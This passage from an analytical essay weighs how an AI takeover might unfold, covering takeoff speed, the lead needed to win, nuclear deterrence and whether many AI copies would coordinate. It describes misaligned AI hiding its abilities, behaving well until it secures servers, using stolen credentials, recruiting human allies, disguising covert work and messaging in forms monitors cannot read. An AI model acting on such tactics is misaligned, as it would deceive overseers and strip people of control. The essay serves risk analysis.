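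Money can also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more and its developers can spend the income on chips and further research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough, but Cunningham and colleagues' data cannot yet confirm that it does.

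The date of full automation is a separate question from the speed of takeoff. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without human involvement. He works at a company that is trying to automate this research, so he knows much that outsiders don't, but he also has a stake in the answer. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters in this field have no record of resolved predictions to check their judgement against. Even if the date were correct, the length of takeoff would remain uncertain, because the feedback loop of AI improving AI could still be weak when people stop taking part.

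### Intelligence cannot skip the experiments

Even if the loop becomes strong, an AI might need slow experiments before it could use its intelligence to take over. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) examines this objection with a simulation in which researchers search for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses, but each test takes just as long.

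Suppose one hypothesis in ten is productive. A weaker researcher picks the best one 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, so 19 per cent of its tests succeed. A stronger researcher picks the best one 90 per cent of the time, so 91 per cent of its tests succeed and it makes discoveries nearly five times as fast. If productive hypotheses become rarer, its advantage grows towards a limit of nine times, the ratio of 90 to 10 per cent. If a test takes a month, the stronger researcher still needs about a month for each discovery.

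Luuk argues that this creates a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. Superior intelligence helps little when the problem is easy. In the easiest version of the simulation, the stronger researcher finished only 1.8 times as fast as the weaker one. When three quarters of the hypotheses were useless, its advantage rose to 7.5 times, but mainly because the weaker researcher slowed down, while the stronger one took 13 steps instead of 12. So intelligence gives a large advantage only on problems that need many uncertain tests, and in the physical world such tests take time. Even a researcher that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

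The ceiling on the advantage follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, so the simulation cannot confirm that real intelligence has such a ceiling. A real superintelligence might run a thousand tests at once, or design one experiment to answer ten questions. Luuk acknowledges that the model leaves out discovery by reasoning alone and the reuse of earlier results, and says it is not an empirical model of real AI systems. The point about delay is stronger, because an AI that needs to know how a virus behaves over three months in a living animal has to wait three months or trust a prediction.

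This objection applies much less to the research loop itself. AI researchers mostly test code, and a short test may take minutes. The longest training runs still take months, which Davidson's model takes into account, but an AI could look for improvements that need only short runs. Luuk accepts that digital work can escape the dilemma, because tests can be quick even when the search is large and uncertain. An AI could therefore become superintelligent in software while knowing no more biology than its training data and published papers contain.

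An AI might try to take over by digital means alone. Luuk mentions that it could transfer money at machine speed or use stolen credentials to reconfigure cloud computing services. Neither requires new science, and both could happen before anyone reacted. Requiring independent approval helps. When Luuk changed the digital simulation to include ten steps that required slow authorisation, the stronger researcher's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. But companies have commercial reasons to remove approvals that slow their AI down. And an AI that seized many networks in an afternoon would still depend on power plants run by people, a problem Sotala raised.

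Because of the digital exception, a fast rise in intelligence is more plausible than an equally fast takeover of the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might improve quickly at optimising algorithms and other work that is easy to check, without similar gains in the rest of the economy. A company's AI could then be close to superintelligent at coding and hacking while most people noticed little change in the AI they used at work.

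### How much warning each takeoff would give

This evidence does not rule out any length of takeoff, but it supports some lengths much better than others. The warnings below depend on the AI not hiding its abilities.

| Takeoff from human level | What it would require | Warning it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | A new kind of AI far above the trend, or software gains that need no long training runs | Hours to days, unless earlier systems had already alarmed people |
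| One month to a year | AI automates nearly all AI research, and returns stay high | Weeks to a year, plus perhaps three years as AI approaches human level |
| One year to several years | The loop works, but chips, experiments or human tasks slow it | Several years |
| A decade or more | Returns fall, and extra spending no longer makes up for them | A decade or more, with time to learn from failures |

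The shortest takeoffs have the least support. Even at ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. To fit it into three days, AI research would have to run about 120 times as fast as today. The measurements from 2026 show nothing close to this, although they could not be used to predict the invention of a new kind of AI.

A takeoff of months to a few years fits the models and the data better. Where it falls in that range matters a great deal for resistance. If the officials who needed 60 days to shut a system down got their first sign at the start of takeoff, they would be too late in a one-month takeoff but would have about ten months to spare in a one-year takeoff. They would do better to start their 60 days before AI reaches human level, and could use the signal Sarma and colleagues suggest, which is AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's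 26 per cent measures something slightly different, but it was 1 per cent five months earlier, so a government that waits for the halfway mark before it makes a plan may need one soon.

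## How large a lead would make resistance hopeless, and could anyone keep it?

If takeoff lasts months or years, several developers will probably reach each level of capability at about the same time. Governments, armies and rival AI systems would be improving too. To win, one AI system would need a lead big enough to defeat all of them, and would need to keep it long enough to use it.

### Two ways to judge the size of a decisive lead

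Writers on takeover have two very different intuitions about how big the lead must be. On the economic view, everybody else will oppose anyone who openly tries to take over the world, so a challenger needs a large share of whatever decides the contest, perhaps economic output, weapons or computing power. A commenter under *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a later essay by Kokotajlo ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), uses this view to set an upper limit on the lead needed, arguing that an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by ordinary military force, without new weapons or a gift for manipulation.

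Some people have gained vast power from almost nothing. In 1920 Hitler controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he ruled much of Europe. Cyrus the Great is said to have ruled just under half of humanity, though population figures for the sixth century BC are rough guesses. If people with ordinary human abilities could get that far, an AI might not need to be vastly more capable to take over the world. But no one has ever ruled the whole world, and Hitler lost the territory he had conquered.

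The two views conflict less than they seem to. The economic calculation applies once everyone has united against the challenger, while the historical cases show how much a challenger can gain before then. Hitler took Austria and most of Czechoslovakia without a war, and he needed a large share of Europe's industry only after other powers had decided to fight him.

How large a lead an AI needs therefore depends partly on when people start to resist. An AI that alarms nobody until late can win with a much smaller lead than one that alarms everyone at the start, because by then it may own much of what its opponents would have fought with.

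### Starting from inside the economy

The brain in a box starts with no money, machines or allies, so it has to be superb at hacking or persuasion to get them. In most of the gradual scenarios, AI systems already run factories, warehouses and drones when the conflict begins, because people gave them those jobs. They only need to turn this equipment against its owners, which may depend more on competent robotics than on brilliant persuasion. In part 1 of "What failure looks like", people hand over so much that the systems never have to win a fight.

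Suppose an AI could outlast any opposition if it controlled 60 per cent of a country's electricity. If it started with none, it would have to seize all 60 per cent from operators who were trying to stop it. If power companies had already put it in charge of 50 per cent, it would need only another 10, and the operators would have to take back plants they might no longer know how to run.

An AI may also depend less on human-run power plants over time. The researcher Vadim Kosoy observes in a comment under Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that as people automate more infrastructure, an AI can more easily survive without humans and has more systems to attack.

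Sotala argues that if attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, without a general lead. He draws on the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that an attacker needs only one success, so defenders have to stop every attack. If defenders have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of twenty independent attacks, they have only about a 36 per cent chance of stopping them all. Schneier adds that society still mostly wins, because attackers usually can't do enough damage to bring it down. An engineered plague might be an exception.

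An AI's goals affect how large a lead it needs. Sotala notes that an AI that wanted to make the people now alive happy could hardly use a plague, and would have to find a gentler and probably more difficult method. An AI that cared only about calculating digits of pi would not have this constraint.

### Nuclear weapons

To avoid retaliation from a nuclear power, an attacker has to stop every weapon that country could fire back. Two nuclear powers deter each other as long as each has a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. A country with this capability could destroy the leader's cities even if it were far behind in every other technology.

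On the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that even a very large lead in AI might not overcome nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters it considers vital. In disputes between nuclear powers, the side willing to run the greater risk often prevails, even if the other side is richer.

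Lalwani describes three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever is left.

Submarines are the main difficulty for the first method. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, where radar is almost useless because seawater blocks it. Searchers have to rely on sound, but modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but Winter-Levy doubts that this would overcome these physical limits, especially if the other side plays recordings of submarines from underwater loudspeakers.

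A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker has to destroy every one of a country's submarines. Suppose the country has ten at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 60 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, the figure is 90 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of getting all ten, the attacker needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure of each.

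AI might do better against missile launchers that travel by road. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably has far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is well suited to finding a known vehicle in a mass of images. But defenders can cheaply hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive faster, none of which requires an AI as good as the attacker's.

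A cyberattack on the command network avoids the multiplication, because one success could disable every weapon. The summary of the interview calls this perhaps the most plausible route. A bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles, but the network that connects it to the submarines may still be vulnerable to cyberattack. However, the attacker can't rehearse on the real network or practise a first strike against the real arsenal. Even if an AI told a president that the plan was certain to work, Lalwani doubts that the president would risk the country's cities on that claim.

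Other writers expect a large enough lead to overcome all this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects their statements under the name "dominance doctrine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts that superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Robot factories, for example, might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could undermine mutual deterrence. A successful first strike might then begin and end a war between great powers within hours.

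AI could also make weapons harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Hendrycks's view with that of Edward Geist, who thinks AI may improve deception more than detection and become a "fog of war machine". Amadori and colleagues list such a machine among the weapons a leader might gain. But if AI makes all battlefield information less reliable, it should mostly help the defender, because the attacker has to find every weapon and the defender needs to hide only a few.

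Another weakness of Aschenbrenner's interceptors is that building thousands of them per missile would take an enormous programme, which rivals could see and answer. Winter-Levy worries more about less visible improvements. If one country suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence it already collected, others might not notice that their launchers had become easy to find. He told Rodriguez that the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened countries can adapt. If it does, there could be dangerous periods even without a fast takeoff. The leader would face some delay too, because armed forces take a long time to test a new system and rewrite their plans around it.

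This debate is about countries, but a misaligned AI would have no citizens to protect, and a nuclear war would harm it less as it came to depend less on human industry. People might not know whom to retaliate against, or the AI might be running in data centres in their own country. It might also gain control of a government and its nuclear arsenal. Nuclear weapons are therefore a serious obstacle to open conquest from abroad but a much smaller one to a takeover from within.

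### Thirty years at ten to a hundred times the speed

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. Many people conclude that no single project could then pull away from the rest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but disputed that conclusion. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world.

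Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. One warship of a new type could often defeat an entire fleet of the old type. He also used the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If 30 years was a decisive lead in the industrial era, then 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) when it is 100 times as fast.

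A commenter disputed the historical claim, objecting that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the industry of that time couldn't have supplied them. Kokotajlo first replied that Germany would have conquered western Europe before that mattered, but later conceded that the commenter might be right. The commenter also mentioned Afghanistan, where the Taliban fought the United States with weapons left over from the Soviet war and eventually won. Winter-Levy likewise cites Afghanistan and Vietnam to show that technological superiority doesn't always bring political control.

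Those two defeats are better evidence of how hard it is to govern people than of how hard it is to destroy them. The United States wanted a friendly, functioning Afghan state, and the Taliban could prevent that by surviving. An AI that wanted only land and electricity wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

Critics also objected that to pull so far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use the public ideas as well as its own.

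Suppose a leader finds 12 ideas a year and hoards them all. Nine rivals find 10 each, publish 5 and hoard 5. After a year, the leader has its own 12 ideas and the 45 that the rivals published, which makes 57. Each rival has its own 10 and the 40 that the other eight published, which makes 50. The leader is 7 ideas ahead, although it found only 12 ideas and its rivals together found 90. After two years it is 14 ahead. If projects with more ideas also discover new ones faster, as Kokotajlo expects, the gap grows even faster.

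The model depends on the leading project keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because the people and institutions would be much the same as now. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. He also thought investors or a parent company could support a leading project for about five years without making it sell its discoveries.

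In the future Kokotajlo sketched, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Spying and sales cut that lead to six months. He equated the six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals only 5 to 50 years. He may have assumed that progress would be even faster by that point, but at the lower end of his own range the lead is still far short of the 30 years needed.

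### Coalitions against a leader

Rivals could also join forces against the leader. Kokotajlo rates the strength of countries at war on a scale like the one used for chess players. By his estimate, Germany was perhaps 400 points stronger than Poland in 1939, but by 1941 the Axis powers together were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which gave their opponents roughly an 85 per cent chance of winning. In the industrial era, countries could likewise have united against one that hoarded its inventions, and refused to share their own with it.

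Kokotajlo replied that coalitions to share AI research would be harder to run than trade embargoes, because the research depends on a few exceptional people who talk to each other face to face. That described the field reasonably well in 2019, but the argument becomes less convincing as AI systems do more of the research, since allies could pool their chips and copy models between data centres.

He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That supports his literal claim that one project could come out on top, but it changes what the claim implies, because a broad alliance that overtook a dangerous leader would have resisted successfully, at least if it could trust its own AI.

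A coalition also needs to know whom it is against. If the leader keeps its progress secret, its rivals may not realise how far ahead it is until even their pooled resources could not close the gap. Secrecy can therefore lengthen a lead as well as delay opposition to it.

### Ideas and clock time

In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of the argument. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One counts the ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is clock time, meaning how long the rival will need to get where the leader is now. When everyone speeds up, the same number of ideas is worth less time:

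| Lead in ideas | At 100 ideas a year | At 1,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 3,000 | 30 years | 3 years |

Kokotajlo reads history as showing that a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas in this example, was decisive at the old speed of progress. A project that starts three years ahead leads by only 300 ideas. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the project doesn't add to those 300, its lead shrinks to less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it has to find another 2,700 ideas that its rivals don't have. Kokotajlo had assumed that a three-year lead at the start might last, but he came to think that keeping one through a gradual takeoff was almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

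He compared the projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens if every project keeps all its discoveries to itself. In a more realistic case, the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

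Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that technology projects fairly often have leads of that length. A commenter suggested that his main claim therefore survived. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage, but he thought the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely research is spread among projects, the more a general acceleration shrinks any one project's lead.

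Concentrated research is the main exception. Kokotajlo guessed that if a single corporation did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough. The leader would then produce much of the technological progress itself and could choose not to share it.

Christiano, whose forecast had started the argument, also conceded more than Kokotajlo expected. He agreed that a major world power might pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this took. He doubted only that a smaller body, such as a company, could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he had in mind a company, probably one already taken over by its own AI, gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than by war. If that is possible, Christiano's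 distinction between world powers and companies is less reassuring than it seems, and the lead that matters is in influence over officials.

Another commenter asked whether power might depend on a project's lead in ideas rather than its lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", and called his own model "a bit janky". If a lead of 3,000 ideas is decisive however fast they come, then the time needed for a decisive lead shrinks as progress accelerates, as he had assumed. But a leader may also need calendar time to turn its ideas into a winning advantage. If it takes two years to build a drone fleet and teach an army to use it, a project three months ahead can't do this before its rivals catch up, however many ideas it has in those months. Kokotajlo hoped somebody would find data on whether the years needed for a decisive lead have fallen as the number of ideas per year has risen. Without such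 data, nobody can say with much confidence how long a lead would have to be.

Another comment partly supported Kokotajlo's older view. If technology speeds up while leaks, spying and public institutions stay at the same pace, hoarding becomes easier than in any earlier acceleration. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past, but he was unsure whether this was enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

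### How long leads lasted up to 2026

Epoch AI measured how long AI developers stay ahead by tracking which model had the highest score on its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 there were 17 different leaders, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The jumps between leaders also became smaller, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

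Seven weeks is an underestimate of how long a company stays ahead of its rivals. The model that took the lead often came from the same company as the one it replaced. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was in front for 194 days. Some other changes of leader rested on differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

Other comparisons show longer gaps. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed models, or six months by a stricter test of catching up. In hacking and other cyber skills, the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026). Epoch AI also reports that the United States has produced every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models trailing by an average of seven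 months and a range of 4 to 14.

The last column below divides 30 years by each gap to show how fast the world would have to be changing for that gap to be decisive under Kokotajlo's rule.

| Gap | Length | Speed at which it would equal 30 industrial years |
|---|---|---|
| Median stay of a leading model since 2024 | About 7 weeks | About 220 times |
| Best open model behind best closed model | 4 months | 90 times |
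| OpenAI's run with o1-mini and o1 | 194 days | About 56 times |
| Chinese models behind American ones, on average | 7 months | About 51 times |
| GPT-4 ahead of all others | 352 days | About 31 times |

All of these speeds except the first fall within Christiano's range of 10 to 100, so even today's ordinary gaps might be decisive in a gradual takeoff if they stayed the same length while everything sped up. But Kokotajlo withdrew that assumption. If progress became ten times as fast and the United States kept only its present lead in ideas over China, the gap would shrink from seven months to about three weeks, while a decisive lead at that speed would be three years.

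A country or company would therefore have to widen its lead many times over during the takeoff, not just stay ahead. Most leads so far have been too short-lived to suggest that this is easy. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's claim to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead "for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". By June 2026 this hadn't happened, although those later cycles had barely begun.

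### Leads that nobody outside can see

Epoch AI's index can only compare models that outsiders can test, and Epoch warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The index may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have worked harder to pass. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the gap would be closer to eight months than four.

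Unreleased models don't necessarily change the order of the leading companies. If each has an unreleased model three months ahead of its product, the gaps between them stay the same. The danger is that one company holds back much more than the others. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading projects stop publishing just as their research accelerates, so they might fall in the public rankings while their real lead grew. An outsider relying on the index would then see a close race among the companies still releasing models.

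A single index can also hide a lead in one skill, because the company that has it might look average on everything else. The same commenters who discussed Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" advantage across many abilities from a "tall" one in a single important ability. The gap between open and closed models is already longer in cyber skills than it is overall, and Sotala's argument suggests that a tall lead in hacking or biology could be more dangerous than a broad one.

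### Small steps and stolen models

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give further reasons to doubt that anyone would get far enough ahead. They think there may be no single level of AI that beats everything below it, though people who expect a decisive advantage often imagine one. An AI at level 30 might overwhelm opponents at level 15 but not opponents at level 29. They also think military strength may depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is advancing comparatively slowly. A leader could then have better drone designs than its rivals but still have too few drones.

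Rivals can also catch up by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months' work is unlikely to bring them to level 4 or 5. A country that steals the leading model's weights wipes out most of the lead in a day, provided it has the chips and expertise to run the model. A rival might also narrow the gap legally or semi-legally through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. A country that feared permanent defeat might sabotage or attack the leader's data centres.

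They don't regard any of this as conclusive. AI might help companies defend their networks better than it helps thieves break in, and if each model finds much more efficient ways to train the next, the leader could move several levels ahead before anyone stole the previous one. Aschenbrenner expects something like this, and Amadori and colleagues quote his view that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of only a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. The crucial uncertainty is whether a leader's research speeds up much more than its rivals'. If it does, a lead of a few months may be enough, but leads shrink if everyone accelerates together.

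Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that an intelligence explosion might not help the country that starts it, because the faster AI develops, the more likely people are to lose control of it. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it doesn't show that nobody will have a decisive advantage, since the AI that escaped control might have one.

Theft is also a limited safeguard. It stops one company or country from dominating the others, which makes an open conquest less likely, but a thief who copies a misaligned model gets its goals along with its abilities. If one country stole such a model from another, the two would be evenly matched, but both would be relying on a system they couldn't trust.

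## Must the AI side act as one agent?

Human resistance depends a great deal on whether copies of a stolen, misaligned model serve two rival governments or secretly work together. In the brain-in-a-box story there is only one AI, so no other AI can warn people about the plan, accept an offer to betray it, or fight on the human side. If the AI side has several members, any of them could do these things, and a single defector could give people their first clear sign that they have an opponent.

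The AI side could act together as a single system, as copies of one model, or as models from different companies. A single system makes one set of plans. Copies run separately, on different tasks and under different instructions, but they share the same weights and so probably many of the same goals. Models from different companies don't share weights, so they need a reason to cooperate and a way to do it. The more separate decisions have to come out the same way, the harder it is to explain why no AI defects.

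### An army of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Like Davidson, he relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. For a human-level AI that arrives around 2036, he assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and running takes 10^14 operations a second. The developer could therefore use the computing power from training to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or to run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves.

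Readers asked how a company that had spent its whole budget on training could pay for this. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably put up as much again once it worked. The copies could also earn money, rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions.

People could still cut the power if they recognised the danger. Karnofsky expects the copies to behave well until they have secured places to run that people won't shut down. They might recruit human allies to rent servers and property, or use a company's data centre for their own work while making it appear to be doing the company's. Keeping AI scarce might not help much, because many chips would not yet be running AI, and one escaped system could fill them with copies of itself and meet little competition. People might then face a more united opponent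 than they would if AI systems were more common.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among AI systems doesn't protect people if the systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against humans. The important comparison is then between the combined strength of the AI systems and that of humanity. He is answering the common objection that if many companies and governments have AI, their systems will keep one another in check.

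This answer is sound but limited, because Karnofsky assumes from the start that the AI systems coordinate. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow them. He shows that the systems could win if they united, but leaves open whether they would. One reader suggested that even a small difference between the goals of two powerful systems might end their cooperation. Karnofsky thought the answer was unclear, but that systems developed in very similar ways could easily have more in common with each other than with people.

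### Factions that follow the base model

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reports that Kokotajlo expects perhaps three to ten companies to be able to train the largest models. Each would adapt its main model to thousands of jobs. If companies do this mostly through instructions, as they often do today, a system's deepest values will come from its original training. All copies of one company's model would then belong to one faction and behave more like an ant colony than a million individuals. The factions might make treaties with each other, as countries do, while people would bargain from a weak position because they have billions of competing aims.

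If companies retrained each copy heavily for its job, a missile-defence system and a traffic system might end up with different values despite their common origin. People would then have more factions to bargain with, and each would be smaller. Alexander asked whether such diversity was worth promoting as a safety measure. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but he also thought too many things would have to go right first.

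Smaller factions might also be more willing to accept a deal. Alexander describes an amnesty in which a company or government rewards any misaligned AI that gives itself up, for instance with its own data centre. An AI that expected to rule the world would refuse, but one that could hope only for a minor place in another's coalition might accept. Researchers could then study what had gone wrong and recall the other copies. Kokotajlo mainly worries that people would break their promise and that the AI would anticipate this.

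### How many have to keep the secret?

Suppose ten factions know about a planned takeover and each has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that the plan stays secret depends heavily on whether they decide separately.

| How the ten factions decide | Chance that the plan stays secret |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | 35% (0.9 to the power of 10) |
| Half the time as one, otherwise independently | 62% |
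| In three blocs, each of which decides as one | 73% |
| All ten always decide as one | 90% |

Each faction is equally likely to talk in every row. Only the correlation between them changes.

Correlation matters even more with copies because there are far more of them. If a million copies knew the plan and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, the secret would survive only about 37 per cent of the time. Even near-perfect loyalty in each copy would not reliably keep the secret unless the copies tended to be loyal or disloyal together.

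Shared weights would make AI systems more likely to act alike, and similar training data and methods at different companies might too. Shared surroundings could have the same effect. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, the Cooperative AI Foundation's research strategist, warns of "sudden turns", in which many agents become misaligned at once because they have all met the same trigger, perhaps in a company's shared code. The agents wouldn't need a long-standing plan, or even to talk to each other.

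Correlation helps people in one way. When ten factions that decide as one do defect, all ten report the plan, and ten reports are much harder to dismiss than one. People may not believe a lone informer. If they acted on only one report in five, each independent faction's chance of raising an effective alarm would fall from 10 to 2 per cent, and the plan would go unopposed about 82 per cent of the time.

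### One survivor or several?

This assumes there are several factions. The leading AI might disable its rivals before they could expose or oppose anything. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of how many superintelligences to expect the "polarity problem". In a draft paper, they model it as a race between attack and defence.

In the simplest version, the first AI starts to prepare an attack as soon as it is able to. The second reaches the same stage later and starts to prepare a defence. The first wins if its attack takes less time to prepare than the second's lag and defence put together:

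attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose the second AI is 15 days behind the first and needs 3 days to defend itself. It is safe on day 18, so an attack that takes 30 days comes too late and both systems survive. If the second AI is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, it loses long before it can defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein let each time vary around values like these, and put the chance of a single winner at about 0.3 per cent in the first case and almost 100 per cent in the second.

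The length of takeoff drops out of the calculation, because the model assumes that it delays both systems equally. A fast takeoff favours a single winner only if it lengthens the lag or makes attacks quicker relative to defences. Several other things do affect the result:

- Attacks may be quicker to prepare than defences, at least in hacking. If attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in a network, they will probably find different ones, and the attack succeeds. This favours a single winner, however short the lag.
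- Sudden jumps in capability lengthen the lag and favour a single winner. A crowded field of developers shortens it.
- An AI that would suffer badly from a failed attack, perhaps because the survivors would stop trading with it, has more reason to leave its rivals alone.
- An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself first.
- More rivals make complete victory harder. A leader with a 90 per cent chance against each of four independent rivals has only a 66 per cent chance of beating them all.

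Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacks will take less time than the lag or the defence. On their example figures, someone confident that the lag will be months and that attacks and defences will take days should expect a single winner at least 92 per cent of the time. The recent median lead among public models, about seven weeks, would be more than enough if an attack took days to prepare, but far too short if it took a year and defences were quick.

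They also argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligences. If each new system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single winner gives people a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would share those values. By the arithmetic above, even ten independent systems would include at least one such system 65 per cent of the time, and that system would be the one most likely to warn people. But if every company used the same flawed alignment method, there might be no such system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a long war between AI systems could kill people as bystanders.

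### When the rivals make a deal

The model assumes that AI systems don't avoid conflict by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption with the political scientist James Fearon's argument that rational opponents may still fight if they can gain by lying about their strength or can't trust each other to keep a bargain. If a weaker AI gives some of its resources to a stronger one, the stronger one still has as much reason to attack as before.

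The best-known stories of many AI systems taking over without effective resistance depend on such bargains. In Critch's Flash Economy, a breakthrough allows several systems to become superintelligent within months. They avoid war by agreeing to divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. Each system also runs much of an industry, such as construction or electricity, and tries to maximise production. In the first year, people get free housing and food, and the systems slant the news to keep them happy. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy. Any country that tries to slow it down falls behind, and the factories are too well defended to attack. The systems then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

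In the ending of *AI 2027* where humanity loses, an American and a Chinese AI system are on opposite sides of an arms race. Their governments let them negotiate a peace treaty, and the two systems design a joint successor that is supposed to enforce the treaty but really serves their own goals. People welcome the end of the arms race, and the successor later kills them with biological weapons.

In both stories, the agreement removes the main reason for an AI to betray the others. A system that is losing to its rivals might want human help, but one with a guaranteed share has little to gain from telling people anything. The stories still have to explain why each system trusts the others to keep the agreement. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander wonders whether AI systems could edit each other's weights so that both wanted to comply with a treaty. People have no comparable way to bind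 themselves. If such editing worked, it would remove one of Fearon's two causes of war, though each side would need to inspect the other's weights and understand them well enough to check the change.

The systems also need to communicate without people understanding them. According to Alexander, this separates the two endings of *AI 2027*. In the ending where humanity loses, the systems exchange raw numerical states that no person can read. In the ending where humanity survives, companies accept slower progress and require the systems to communicate in English, weaker AI checks the messages, and no plot succeeds.

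### Copies that disagreed

In recent experiments with groups of AI agents, copies of one model have been less united than Kokotajlo's ant colony. According to tbreak, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own mathematical persona. The researchers asked them to prove 71 conjectures, told them not to cheat, and gave them a message board and a shared library of accepted proofs.

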